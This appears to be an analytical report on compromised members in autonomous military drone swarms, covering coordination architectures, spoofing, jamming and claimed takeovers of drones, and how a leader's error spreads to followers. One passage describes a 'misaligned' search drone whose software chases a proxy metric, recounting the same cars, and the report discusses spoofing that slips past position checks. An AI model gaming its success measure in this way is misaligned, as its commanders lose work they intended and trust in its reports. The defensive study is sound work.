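# Compromised Members and Human Command in Autonomous Military Swarms

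## Military swarms, their three architectures and the ways a member can be compromised

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions with one another without a person steering each one. The vehicles, or members, may be aircraft, boats, ground robots or a mixture. People still command the swarm by choosing its mission, area and limits, and software on board the vehicles determines where each one goes and what it does. Engineers took the idea from animals. A colony of ants finds a short route to food, and a flock of starlings turns together, though no ant or bird directs the rest. Armed forces hope to use swarms to search large areas, patrol borders, clear mines, draw fire away from crewed aircraft and overwhelm air defences by number.

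A fault in one member of a swarm can spread to others through the links that connect them. One vehicle may receive a false satellite position, fall under an enemy's control, or run software that pursues a goal its commander never intended. Its neighbours may then act on what it sends them. How far the fault spreads depends a good deal on whether the swarm coordinates by following a leader, by exchanging values until all members agree, or by responding to marks in the environment or on a shared map. It also depends on what the human commander can still see and do from a distance.

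### A swarm, or many drones with one pilot

Experts have no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a broad working definition: several robots that coordinate their actions in pursuit of a common goal. Some experts accept two vehicles as a swarm and others require at least forty, but size alone is not enough. The 1,218 drones that Intel flew in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics probably do not qualify, because an external computer commanded each drone and none made any decisions.

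A swarm differs from a salvo in that its vehicles respond to one another. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on a Ukrainian defence news site, describes a hundred drones that take off together on pre-programmed routes as a large salvo, and a hundred that exchange information and redistribute targets after losses as much closer to a swarm. Drones that fly synchronised plans without communicating are a middle case, and from the ground they can look just like a swarm. By this test, Russia's mass raids with Shahed attack drones are salvos, since no public evidence shows the drones reassigning targets among themselves in flight.

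In another arrangement, one operator controls many drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a working example. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click on a single interface and takes manual control only in the last minutes. An assault battalion that used the system for supply runs doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry's account does not describe the drones coordinating with one another, so this is probably one pilot with extensive automation. The same seems true of the Ukrainian unit in *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026), which assigns a whole raid to a single operator because it is short of people. But different software could turn the same aircraft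 into a swarm, and an observer who does not know the algorithms may be unable to tell the difference.

The harder dispute is whether a group that follows one lead vehicle counts as a swarm. Bates and Quick (2025) say in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* that it does not. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. The Blue drones fly scripted formations under one operator, and each picks out a nearby enemy for itself. The Red drones share a picture of the battle over short-range links, assign one drone to each target, and carry on when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Only Red is a swarm by their definition, because it has no central controller or lead drone whose loss would break up the group. After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, they reported no evidence of such a swarm anywhere.

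Bates heads a start-up that licenses the kind of software the article urges the Pentagon to ask for, and so has a commercial interest here, but the engineering point still holds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also warn that an attack on a central controller could cripple a whole swarm, yet they treat leader-follower as a standard way of coordinating one, and arguably the best known. Their disagreement with Bates is mostly about whether to call leader-follower groups swarms. The broader usage is more helpful for studying failure, because it includes the clearest case of one bad vehicle misdirecting the rest, and because armed forces will keep building such groups regardless of the name.

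### Command, control and coordination

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate the meanings of "human control of a swarm" into command, control and coordination. Command is what humans order. Control, in their usage, is how tasks reach the members, which is largely a matter of software design. Coordination is how the members then carry out the tasks together.

Commands to a swarm range from the specific to the very general. A person can tell a swarm to go to an area, look for red objects and form a boundary around them, provided that a programmer has already defined "red object" and "boundary". Researchers are also working on broader orders, such as "secure the perimeter", which leave the vehicles to work out the details. In other designs, the operator picks a behaviour from a pre-programmed library, approves plans that the vehicles propose, or may only set limits of time and space. When the US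 Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft, officials asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones set their own paths in flight, so no such plans could exist, and the planners had to learn to think in terms of a box of airspace instead.

The control arrangement determines how an order reaches the swarm's members. The order may go to one vehicle that tasks all the others, to several "squad leaders" that pass it down, or to every member at once by broadcast. In a fourth arrangement, each member carries the library of behaviours and the order selects one.

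*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) still offers the handiest scheme for the last step, coordination. Scharre, a former US Army infantryman then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out four models, from the most centralised to the least. Under centralised control, members send information to a central planner, which tasks each of them individually. Hierarchical control adds squad-level controllers between the planner and the members. In coordination by consensus, members communicate with one another and converge on an answer through votes or auctions. Emergent coordination needs no direct messages. Each member reacts to what its neighbours do, as birds do in a flock, or to changes that others have made in the environment. Scharre calls the second of these mechanisms stigmergy, a term that a French zoologist coined in the 1950s while studying how termites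 build.

The three architectures whose failures researchers can most usefully compare fit onto these models as follows.

| Architecture | Scharre's model | What a member acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | Centralised or hierarchical | A course or task from a designated vehicle |
| Consensus | Coordination by consensus | Values, votes or bids that it exchanges with neighbours until they agree |
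| Stigmergy | Emergent coordination | Marks in the environment or on a shared map |

The categories do not match exactly. Scharre's central planner could be outside the swarm, whereas a leader is one of the vehicles. Emergent coordination includes not only stigmergy but also flocking, in which members watch each other and leave no marks.

Each model has drawbacks. A central planner can reach a good enough answer quickly but needs the bandwidth to collect everyone's data and send instructions back. Voting and auctions can run over thinner links. A swarm that works by marks or observation has no direct messages to jam, but it may need many rounds to find a good solution, and nobody can be sure in advance what it will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the control designs on five attributes, including resilience, predictability and the operator's influence over behaviour, and found none that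 did well on all five. They rated central control as more predictable and broadcasting to the whole group as more resilient. These rankings are their own relative judgements and were not measured in trials.

Real systems are likely to mix the models. A swarm might share data by consensus but take its route from a leader. Scharre suggests a layered swarm in which individual vehicles coordinate emergently, central software assigns work to groups of vehicles, and people make the strategic choices. He also thinks the best swarm would switch models during a mission, using bandwidth when it is available and relying on local decisions when links fail. Mixing models makes safety harder to judge, because a swarm may have the weaknesses of each layer, and a wrong value that enters through one layer can affect decisions in another.

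### How a member goes wrong

Members can go wrong from three different causes, and the remedies differ.

A spoofed member is a working vehicle that acts on false signals. Suppose a drone's satellite receiver accepts counterfeit signals and computes a position five kilometres east of the true one. The drone's software works as designed, and the drone passes the wrong position to its neighbours as a normal reading.

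A hijacked member is under an adversary's control. For example, an enemy might capture a patrol boat and direct it. If the boat still holds its identity keys, the codes members use to recognise one another, the other boats will accept its messages as coming from a member of the swarm. Checking who sent a message won't reveal the hijacking, because the boat's credentials are real.

A misaligned member's own software directs it toward a goal its commander did not intend, which can happen without an enemy deceiving or capturing it. For example, a search drone whose software measures success by the number of vehicles reported may circle one full car park for an hour, repeatedly reporting the same cars, when the commander wanted the whole district covered. If the other drones run the same software, they may well have the same fault.

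A compromised member's neighbours cannot observe the cause, only what reaches them. For them, the main distinction is between a member that stops working and one that misinforms. If a member stops transmitting or crashes, the swarm loses that member's sensors, or perhaps its leader, but nothing false enters the swarm's calculations. A member that misinforms stays on the network and keeps supplying wrong positions, votes or marks.

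Much of the writing on resilient swarms covers only the first kind of compromise, in which a member goes quiet. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe how a swarm can replace a "compromised" central controller by passing the role to, for example, the vehicle with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but their example is a controller that the enemy has destroyed or damaged. The handover needs some sign that the old leader has gone, and a leader that is still flying and issuing plausible but wrong instructions gives no such sign. Bates and Quick likewise praise distributed systems for keeping a group together when vehicles fail and links falter, which are also cases of going quiet.

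Among members that misinform, computer scientists distinguish malicious ones from Byzantine ones. Both break the rules that the others follow, but a malicious member sends every neighbour the same value, while a Byzantine member may send each neighbour a different one. The term "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. If three drones are settling on a common altitude and the right answer is 200 metres, a malicious drone might send 500 to both of the others. A Byzantine drone might send 100 to one and 500 to the other, so the two sound drones would have different evidence of what it reported. A vehicle whose every message reaches all its neighbours in the same form cannot easily send them different values. A defence that withstands Byzantine members also withstands malicious ones, but not necessarily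 the reverse. "Malicious" in this sense does not imply intent, so it also covers a drone whose software has frozen and which keeps broadcasting one wrong number.

Comparing swarm designs requires knowing how much harm a single compromised member does. That harm depends on four things, and a design can do well on one and badly on another. The first is reach, the number of sound members that change their behaviour because of the compromised one. The second is speed. An error that crosses the swarm in two seconds leaves a human supervisor no time to act, whereas one that takes ten minutes may leave plenty. The third is whether the effect outlasts the member's removal. If a search drone has wrongly marked a valley as clear on the shared map, shooting down the drone does not erase the mark, and the others may go on avoiding the valley. The fourth is whether the people in charge can see that something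 is wrong and still have a working means of stopping it.

### What was in service or in testing by late 2026

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that military swarms were not yet operational and that the technology was rather brittle. Six years later, small swarms are used in combat, while much larger ones are still being demonstrated and planned.

Ukraine has gone furthest in using swarms. Militarnyi highlights Styx, a system from the company Swarmer. An operator defines the mission and the target area, and the drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a human command for each step. The groups are small, with three, eight or as many as twenty-five drones. According to Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They help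 to develop such systems, so this is a vendor's figure, and it doesn't show how many missions involved drones working together. In the arrangement they describe, software helps to choose which drone should continue a mission, and a person confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They write that autonomy does not make up for poor information and "can accelerate the consequences".

Russia, by contrast, has far more drones but little coordination among them. It builds thousands of Shahed-type drones a month, according to Militarnyi, and some of its decoys may serve as radio relays during raids. A swarm would need such relays, but they are not enough to make a group of drones a swarm.

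Chinese state television broadcast the first full demonstration of a system called Atlas in March 2026, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports a broader assessment by the state-owned electronics group CETC. CETC considers swarms of identical drones mature and says they can recover by themselves from combat losses, broken communications and electromagnetic interference. It admits to gaps in mixed swarms of air, ground and sea vehicles and in adapting tactics against an opponent, and it complains of too much hype and duplicated work in the industry. Because a state supplier has reason to present its products well, these admissions are more informative than the praise. The recoveries CETC lists are again from loss and disruption, which are different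 problems from a drone that stays on the network and supplies false data.

In the United States the most visible effort is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles by turning a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for machines. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a prize challenge for it in January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to DIU (2026), the contest offered up to $100 million, and companies had to complete each round to enter the next. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the warfare group, wanted people to give orders in plain language, stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus. He also insisted that the human must always understand what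 the system is doing and why.

That last requirement is an aim, and there are no public test results to judge it by. The department announced progress on 19 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), and will publish the outcome when the challenge ends. In UNIDIR's terms, the Orchestrator is chiefly a tool of command. The announcements do not specify how the vehicles under it coordinate, which is a separate choice. One operator's fleet might be a swarm, several swarms, or a large number of vehicles with individual tasks.

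The organisation meant to use such fleets is even newer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and set up an interim team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent later obtained a 30 November memorandum that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president the choice of a first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress to establish the command in full.

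The case for decentralising these forces is older than any of the programmes. Scharre made it in 2015 with an example from the Normandy landings of 1944, when a badly scattered parachute drop ruined the Allies' detailed plans but left the Germans facing small groups in every direction, with no main body to counter. He argued that a swarm without a central controller should have the same advantage and "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", although an enemy might cripple or hijack some of its elements. The example supports the claim about crippling better than the claim about hijacking, because the paratroopers had lost contact with their commanders and each other and were not taking directions from a comrade whom the enemy had turned. A swarm without a controller has no single vehicle that an enemy could seize to command all the others. But members that vote or read one another's marks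 still act on what other members supply, so a hijacker may be able to manipulate them with false information, without giving orders.

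## What is publicly known about deceived, captured and failed uncrewed systems

A compromised member can mislead a swarm only after an enemy deceives or takes over a vehicle, or the vehicle's own software fails. Public reports describe all three, and they range from position records that outsiders can count to unconfirmed boasts. Soldiers and journalists also use the terms for these attacks loosely. After Iran obtained an American RQ-170 spy drone in December 2011, *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) described Iran's claimed method as jamming, Fox News reported it as spoofing, and The Christian Science Monitor called it hijacking in the title *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*.

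Jamming drowns out a radio signal. The vehicle can no longer receive signals from its operator or work out its position by satellite, but it receives no false information. Jamming can also cut a member off from its swarm. Spoofing supplies a counterfeit signal that the vehicle accepts as real, which makes it a spoofed member. In a takeover, the vehicle accepts orders from someone who has no authority over it, which makes it a hijacked member.

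Spoofing and takeover are easy to confuse. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit runs electronic warfare for the 112th Territorial Defence Brigade. He uses "spoofing" to mean sending a Russian drone false commands that appear to come from its operator, which is a takeover by the definitions above. The distinction matters because a drone that accepts a false position needs better navigation, while one that obeys a false operator needs a better way to check who is giving the order.

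### Jamming in Ukraine and the Gulf

Jamming has by far the most evidence behind it. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up a jamming system, and said that the drones began to avoid the position. The maps are one unit's record of its own success, but both armies' spending on countermeasures supports them. Even when jamming doesn't bring drones down, it can force them onto longer routes, which shortens their effective range.

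Russia is fitting its Shahed attack drones with larger antennas that resist jamming. Intelligence officials and experts estimate that Kyiv now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone (Livingstone, 2026, *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*). Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio signal to jam. These drones rose from about a fifth to 70% of those it uses (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Both sides' changes are evidence that jamming works. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage in this contest "is temporary".

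A jammed drone can still be dangerous. On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, which killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that one Ukrainian system was denying the drones their satellite positions and another was cutting the radio links to their operators. He said this left the drones with only their on-board guidance, so they struck essentially anywhere.

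Beskrestnov added that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia had used a different algorithm that day. He works for the government whose defences he was describing, so he may be presenting them favourably, but his account fits the scattered damage. If he is right, the jamming worked as intended by cutting off the Russian operators' control, but this left the choice of what to hit to software, and people still died. The effect of jamming therefore depends heavily on how the drone's owner has programmed it, before take-off, to behave when it loses its link.

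The best numbers on signal interference come from the Persian Gulf, where the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Wired's *Attacks on GPS Spike Amid US and Israeli War on Iran* (2026) reported that within days, interference had affected the satellite navigation or identification signals of more than 1,100 ships. By 6 March, Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) described a growing risk of collisions. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, later told Sky News it had counted more than a million jamming incidents since the war began.

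Merchant ships broadcast their positions, so an outside company can count incidents of interference. Nobody publishes a comparable record for military drones. The counts also give little indication of who was responsible. International Business Times' *Iran's Space Capabilities Are Growing* (2026) reports a Pentagon document on Iran's expanded GPS jamming, but Withington told Sky News that the United States and Gulf states were jamming too. The incidents include spoofing as well as jamming, so the figure of a million measures interference in general.

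### False positions

The RQ-170 is the most famous case of alleged deception and still one of the least settled. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had captured the drone by misleading it about its location. American officials blamed a malfunction, and a senior one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". But The Christian Science Monitor noted that the officials could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft intact. Owano reported that satellite navigation experts thought the method was technically possible but would not bet that Iran had used it.

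The intact airframe somewhat supports Iran's account, since a drone that fails in flight is usually wrecked when it hits the ground, but it does not prove the engineer's story. Iranian lawmakers said at the time that they were in the final steps of breaking the aircraft's secret code. If they had not yet broken it, Iran had probably not been sending the drone commands it would accept, and the evidence would fit deception about position better than a takeover. On that reading, the RQ-170 was spoofed, not hijacked as many headlines said. It was also alone, so the case offers no evidence of how other drones would have responded to it.

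An experiment six months later made the general idea more plausible. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin tested false satellite signals on a small civilian helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The hovering drone accepted the signals, misjudged its height and dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took manual control. Nobody disputes the result, because the researchers owned the drone and watched it happen. But the drone was civilian and relied on open civilian signals, so the test cannot show what happened to a military aircraft over Iran.

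Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory has more recently studied the Gulf. Its *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* raises the possibility that Gulf states are directing interference at their own shores to redirect Iranian-built Shaheds, disrupting their own ships and air traffic in the process. But Beskrestnov says electronic warfare cannot bring down a Shahed or direct it towards a specific area. Both could be right, since a false position might push a drone off its route without giving anyone control over where it goes, and Russia's versions may well resist interference better than Iran's.

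*The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026) reports the boldest claim, which comes from a Ukrainian unit called Night Watch. The unit says that earlier in 2026 its Lima system diverted two Russian ballistic missiles from a government site in Kyiv into the Dnipro River. Although the targets were missiles rather than drones, the case is directly relevant to swarms because, around the same time, navigation apps on many phones in Kyiv placed their users in Peru.

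The false signal reached every receiver in the area, not just the one its senders were targeting. If a swarm were in the same airspace, all its members might be deceived at once, in the same direction. Some defences have each member compare its position with its neighbours', but these work best when most of the neighbours are right. Much of the theory of resilient swarms assumes one bad member among many good ones, which may not describe spoofing well.

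### Takeovers and other captures

The evidence for takeover is thinner, and most of it comes from the side claiming success. Secret told Laichter and Moroziuk that for a time his unit could make Russian drones break off contact with their own controllers and fall to the ground. "For a time" suggests that the Russians found a remedy. This was also much less than a hijacking, because the Ukrainians did not gain a drone they could steer or use to send false data to other Russian drones. An enemy can make a swarm lose a vehicle with one successful false order, but using that vehicle against the swarm requires lasting control and a working connection to the swarm's network.

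In late October 2026 Iran announced that it had taken control of an American MQM-170 drone near the Strait of Hormuz and landed it intact. Washington denied the capture, according to Libertad Digital's *Irán dice que ha capturado un dron estadounidense MQM-170 cerca de Ormuz* (2026). On 16 November the navy of the Revolutionary Guards, which are separate from Iran's regular military and report to the supreme leader, said it had captured another by disrupting its control systems, taking over its flight guidance and bringing it down safely south of Qeshm Island. *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the Guards counted this as the fourth MQM-170 and the eighth drone of any kind that Iran had captured intact in the area. The Iranian state outlet PressTV put the total at ten by 6 December in *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz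 using electronic warfare* (2026).

Griffon Aerospace makes the MQM-170 and sells it as a low-cost aerial target, though customers can also use it to test equipment. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggested that it could be used to provoke Iran's air defences into action so that American forces could gather intelligence on them. That matches the Guards' description of what the November drone was doing and makes it more believable that such drones were there, but it does not establish how Iran got them. If Iran did take over several cheap targets, that would not show it could take over a vehicle with well-protected links.

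A vehicle in enemy hands can look much the same whether the enemy hijacked it or found it. On 8 September, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "trapped" a modern American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle built by the defence firm Anduril. The Pentagon replied that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, and that it was an older model with no classified sonar or radar. Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, could not verify the Iranian account. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* judged from close-up footage that the vehicle was a Dive-LD.

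Both governments agree that the United States lost an underwater drone, but they disagree about why. The American explanation seems more likely, because nothing in the Guards' statement suggests that they controlled the vehicle, and a drone that had stopped working would be easy to pick up. Iran has certainly captured working vessels without needing to deceive or command them. In August 2022 one of the Guards' ships attached a tow line to an American Saildrone, an uncrewed surveillance boat, then released it under pressure from the US Navy. Days later an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day.

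Other Iranian claims from the same month are weaker still. Barrett's *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (2026) reported that an American official denied that a video from Iran showed a Saildrone in flames. When Iran announced the capture of a second underwater vehicle, the US military called the assertion "clearly desperate", according to webindia123's *Clearly desperate* (2026), which cited Al Jazeera. American denials are no more neutral than Iranian announcements, but the physical evidence so far supports Iran's possession of some vehicles much better than its electronic takeover of any.

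The claimed captures are also a small part of American losses. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer*, the United States has lost 69 drones since the war began, including roughly a quarter of its Reapers, large aircraft that cost more than $20 million each.

### Boats that failed without an enemy

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 involved no adversary. In one, during a US Navy test off California in July, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat ran into its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which two sources confirmed. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive (2025) reported that the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave just before the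 impact, and considered this the first high-profile accident of its kind between two drone vessels.

In the other accident, some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing an autonomous BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Toby Magsig, who oversees that software at L3Harris, responded that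 the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of it. Nobody has publicly shown that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

The July collision shows that a member can do harm just by stalling. A stalled boat becomes an obstacle that vehicles working close together have little time to avoid. Reuters did not establish whether the two boats were exchanging data at the time. If they were not, the accident shows that one vehicle's failure can damage another through a collision, which filtering messages cannot prevent.

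The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had stopped responding during a Navy test that May, also off California. Anduril said that failures are a normal part of developing weapons. For swarms, this is the more worrying event because so many boats stopped together. One boat may have disrupted the others, but a fault they all shared is at least as likely, and the two would look the same from shore. BlackSea was building dozens of its boats a month in 2025, so any flaw in the standard model would soon be in many boats.

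### A weak point in the command network

An enemy can start with the command network instead of a vehicle. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the US Army, signed an internal memo on the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million award, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) then brought it to a wide audience.

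Stone quotes Chiulli as complaining that the Army could not control which users saw which data, see what they did, or check that the software was safe. Any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of activity, and several applications from other suppliers had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as a very high risk because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access".

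The suppliers disputed this account in a later Reuters report. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army did not deny the findings, but told Breaking Defense that it had mitigated several of the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most problems had taken days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work (Particle.news, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*).

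In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software to carry the data, applications and AI models of the wider system, as part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). After further trials, including an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July, the U.S. Army said in *Army leaders* that NGC2 was "ready to scale". The flaws of September 2025 are therefore poor evidence about the system of late 2026. However, the assurances come from the Army and its contractors, which have the strongest interest in the programme's success.

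Chiulli's memo described a weakness, not an intrusion, and did not involve a swarm. It matters for swarms because the weakness was in the commander's own network. An enemy who hijacks a drone controls only that member, and the others may still have grounds to doubt what it sends. False orders sent through the commander's network might reach every vehicle that takes orders from it, and they would look properly authorised. The missing log would also have made it hard for investigators to tell a false order from a mistaken one.

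### Why these cases say little about a whole swarm

None of these incidents shows one compromised member misleading the rest of a swarm. Several involve more than one vehicle, but the failures had other causes.

| Case | Vehicles affected | How the trouble reached them |
|---|---|---|
| RQ-170, 2011 | One | Spoofing by Iran's account, malfunction by the American one |
| Texas demonstration, 2012 | One | Spoofing by the experimenters |
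| Interference in Ukraine and the Gulf, 2026 | Many | Outside signals acted on each vehicle directly |
| MQM-170 captures, 2026 | One at a time | Takeover, by Iran's account |
| Collision off California, July 2025 | Two | One boat physically struck the other |
| Stopped boats off California, May 2025 | More than a dozen | Unclear, possibly a shared fault |

Most of these vehicles had no way to pass a false value to another vehicle. Shahed raids appear to be salvos of drones that fly independently, so a deceived drone has little means of deceiving the next. An RQ-170 or a target drone flying alone has no other vehicle to mislead. Armies have learned a great deal about losing vehicles one by one from years of electronic warfare against such aircraft, but almost nothing, at least in public, about how compromise spreads from one vehicle to another.

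Ukraine, where small swarms fly in combat, is the most likely place to find a real case of one swarm member misleading others. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported 100,000 missions, many of them under persistent electronic warfare or without satellite navigation. But they do not say how many missions failed or why, so nobody can use the total to estimate how often one member misled others.

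Secrecy also removes some of the evidence, but unevenly. A unit that found a way to turn a swarm against itself would have good reason to keep quiet, since its advantage would last only until the enemy noticed. The swarm's owners would not want to reveal the weakness either. The Jerusalem Post accuses the Pentagon of concealing even its ordinary drone losses, and Chiulli's memo became public only because somebody leaked it. Captured hardware is the exception because a government can show it on television, which it cannot do with a false entry on a swarm's shared map. Iran released detailed pictures of the Dive-LD within a day or so of its loss.

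The victims might not recognise such a case. If one spoofed drone caused eleven others to search the wrong valley, their operator would probably see a mission that found nothing, and might blame jamming, bad intelligence or a software bug. Iran and the United States still disagree about why a single submarine stopped working. It would be harder to tell whether a drone in a moving group was deceived, hijacked or faulty, and doing so would require logs from several vehicles, some of which the enemy may have destroyed.

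The lack of a swarm among these cases is therefore equally weak evidence that swarms resist subversion and that armies are hiding disasters. To study how one member's error spreads, researchers have had to use mathematical models, simulations and small groups of laboratory robots, where they can choose which member goes wrong and record what all the others do.

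## Leader-follower swarms: what happens when the leader or a follower is compromised

The simplest of these models is a formation in which one vehicle leads and the rest keep their places around it. The leader sends its followers references and tasks. A reference is usually the leader's position and speed, from which each follower works out where it should be, and a task is what the follower should do there. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms in which a human operator sets the goals and chooses the locations of interest, and the leader assigns the jobs and calculates a path for each vehicle. A compromised leader can therefore send its followers to the wrong place or give them the wrong tasks.

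### How followers inherit the leader's error

The most basic formation rule is:

follower position = leader position + fixed offset

*Learning Resilient Formation Control of Drones with Graph Attention Network* (2024) starts from a version of this rule. The leader tracks a planned path and broadcasts its state to all the other drones, each of which holds a constant position relative to it. Suppose the leader should be 1,000 metres along its path, with a follower 50 metres behind it at 950 metres. If the leader is really at 1,300 metres, the follower flies to 1,250, so both are off by 300 metres. The follower's error would be the same for any other offset. Adding more followers doesn't reduce the error, because none of them has a second estimate to compare with the leader's.

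The followers would not discover the problem by comparing positions with one another. The distance between two followers depends only on their offsets, so the leader's error cancels out and the formation keeps its shape in the wrong place. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines a related case, in which false satellite signals shift every drone by the same amount, and shows that checks on relative position miss the shift. It proposes giving a few drones a trusted, independent means of fixing their true position, and using software to recover the positions of all the others from theirs. The method has been tested in simulations with eight vehicles.

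Which of the leader's errors a follower copies also depends on how it locates the leader. If the leader's satellite receiver reads 300 metres too far west, the leader will fly 300 metres too far east while reporting that it is on course. Followers that track it by camera will go off course with it. Followers that use its reported position and have accurate satellite receivers will fly to the right place and find the leader missing from its position in the formation. Followers could detect the error by comparing the leader's reported position with its observed one, but only if engineers have programmed them to make this comparison and respond to a mismatch.

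*Chaotically Paced Transit of an Embedded-Leader Swarm with Local Spring-Damper Formation Control* (2026) models the links between vehicles as springs with dampers. When the leader's pace is steady, the followers settle into position. When the pace keeps changing, they lag behind each change, and their position error stays within limits but never disappears. Some scatter is therefore normal, and an operator cannot treat every straggler as a sign of compromise.

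### The same compromise at different levels

A spoofed leader takes the whole swarm off course, still in formation. The operator may see nothing odd, because a display that relies on the leader's own reports will show the swarm where it should be. A hijacked leader is more dangerous because the enemy can change the swarm's tasks as well as its route. The followers carry out those tasks as their designers intended, and the leader's identity keys are valid. A misaligned leader spreads its mistake through the tasks it assigns. If the search drone that kept circling one car park were the leader, it might send the entire swarm there, and the more reliably the followers obeyed, the less they would search the rest of the district.

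Large swarms usually need middle-level leaders because the top leader cannot communicate directly with every vehicle. If a middle-level leader is spoofed, the followers that take their positions from it shift while the rest of the swarm does not, leaving a gap that somebody might notice. If it is hijacked or misaligned, it can assign the wrong tasks to its branch. It may also affect vehicles outside its branch, because in many hierarchies the robots that pass orders down also pass sensor reports up, and a false report can lead an uncompromised top leader to make a bad decision for the whole swarm.

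*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) addresses this dependence on relays. Its robots build backup paths to the leader in advance, use them to check whether the original path is delivering faulty information, and switch to a backup until the fault clears. Oğuz (2025), in *Resilient coordination in aerial robot swarms*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes these faults as temporary dropouts, delays and noise, which are not deliberate but can build up until coordination fails. A backup path that avoids a hijacked relay would probably help too, though an adversary who knows about the check would be harder to handle than random faults.

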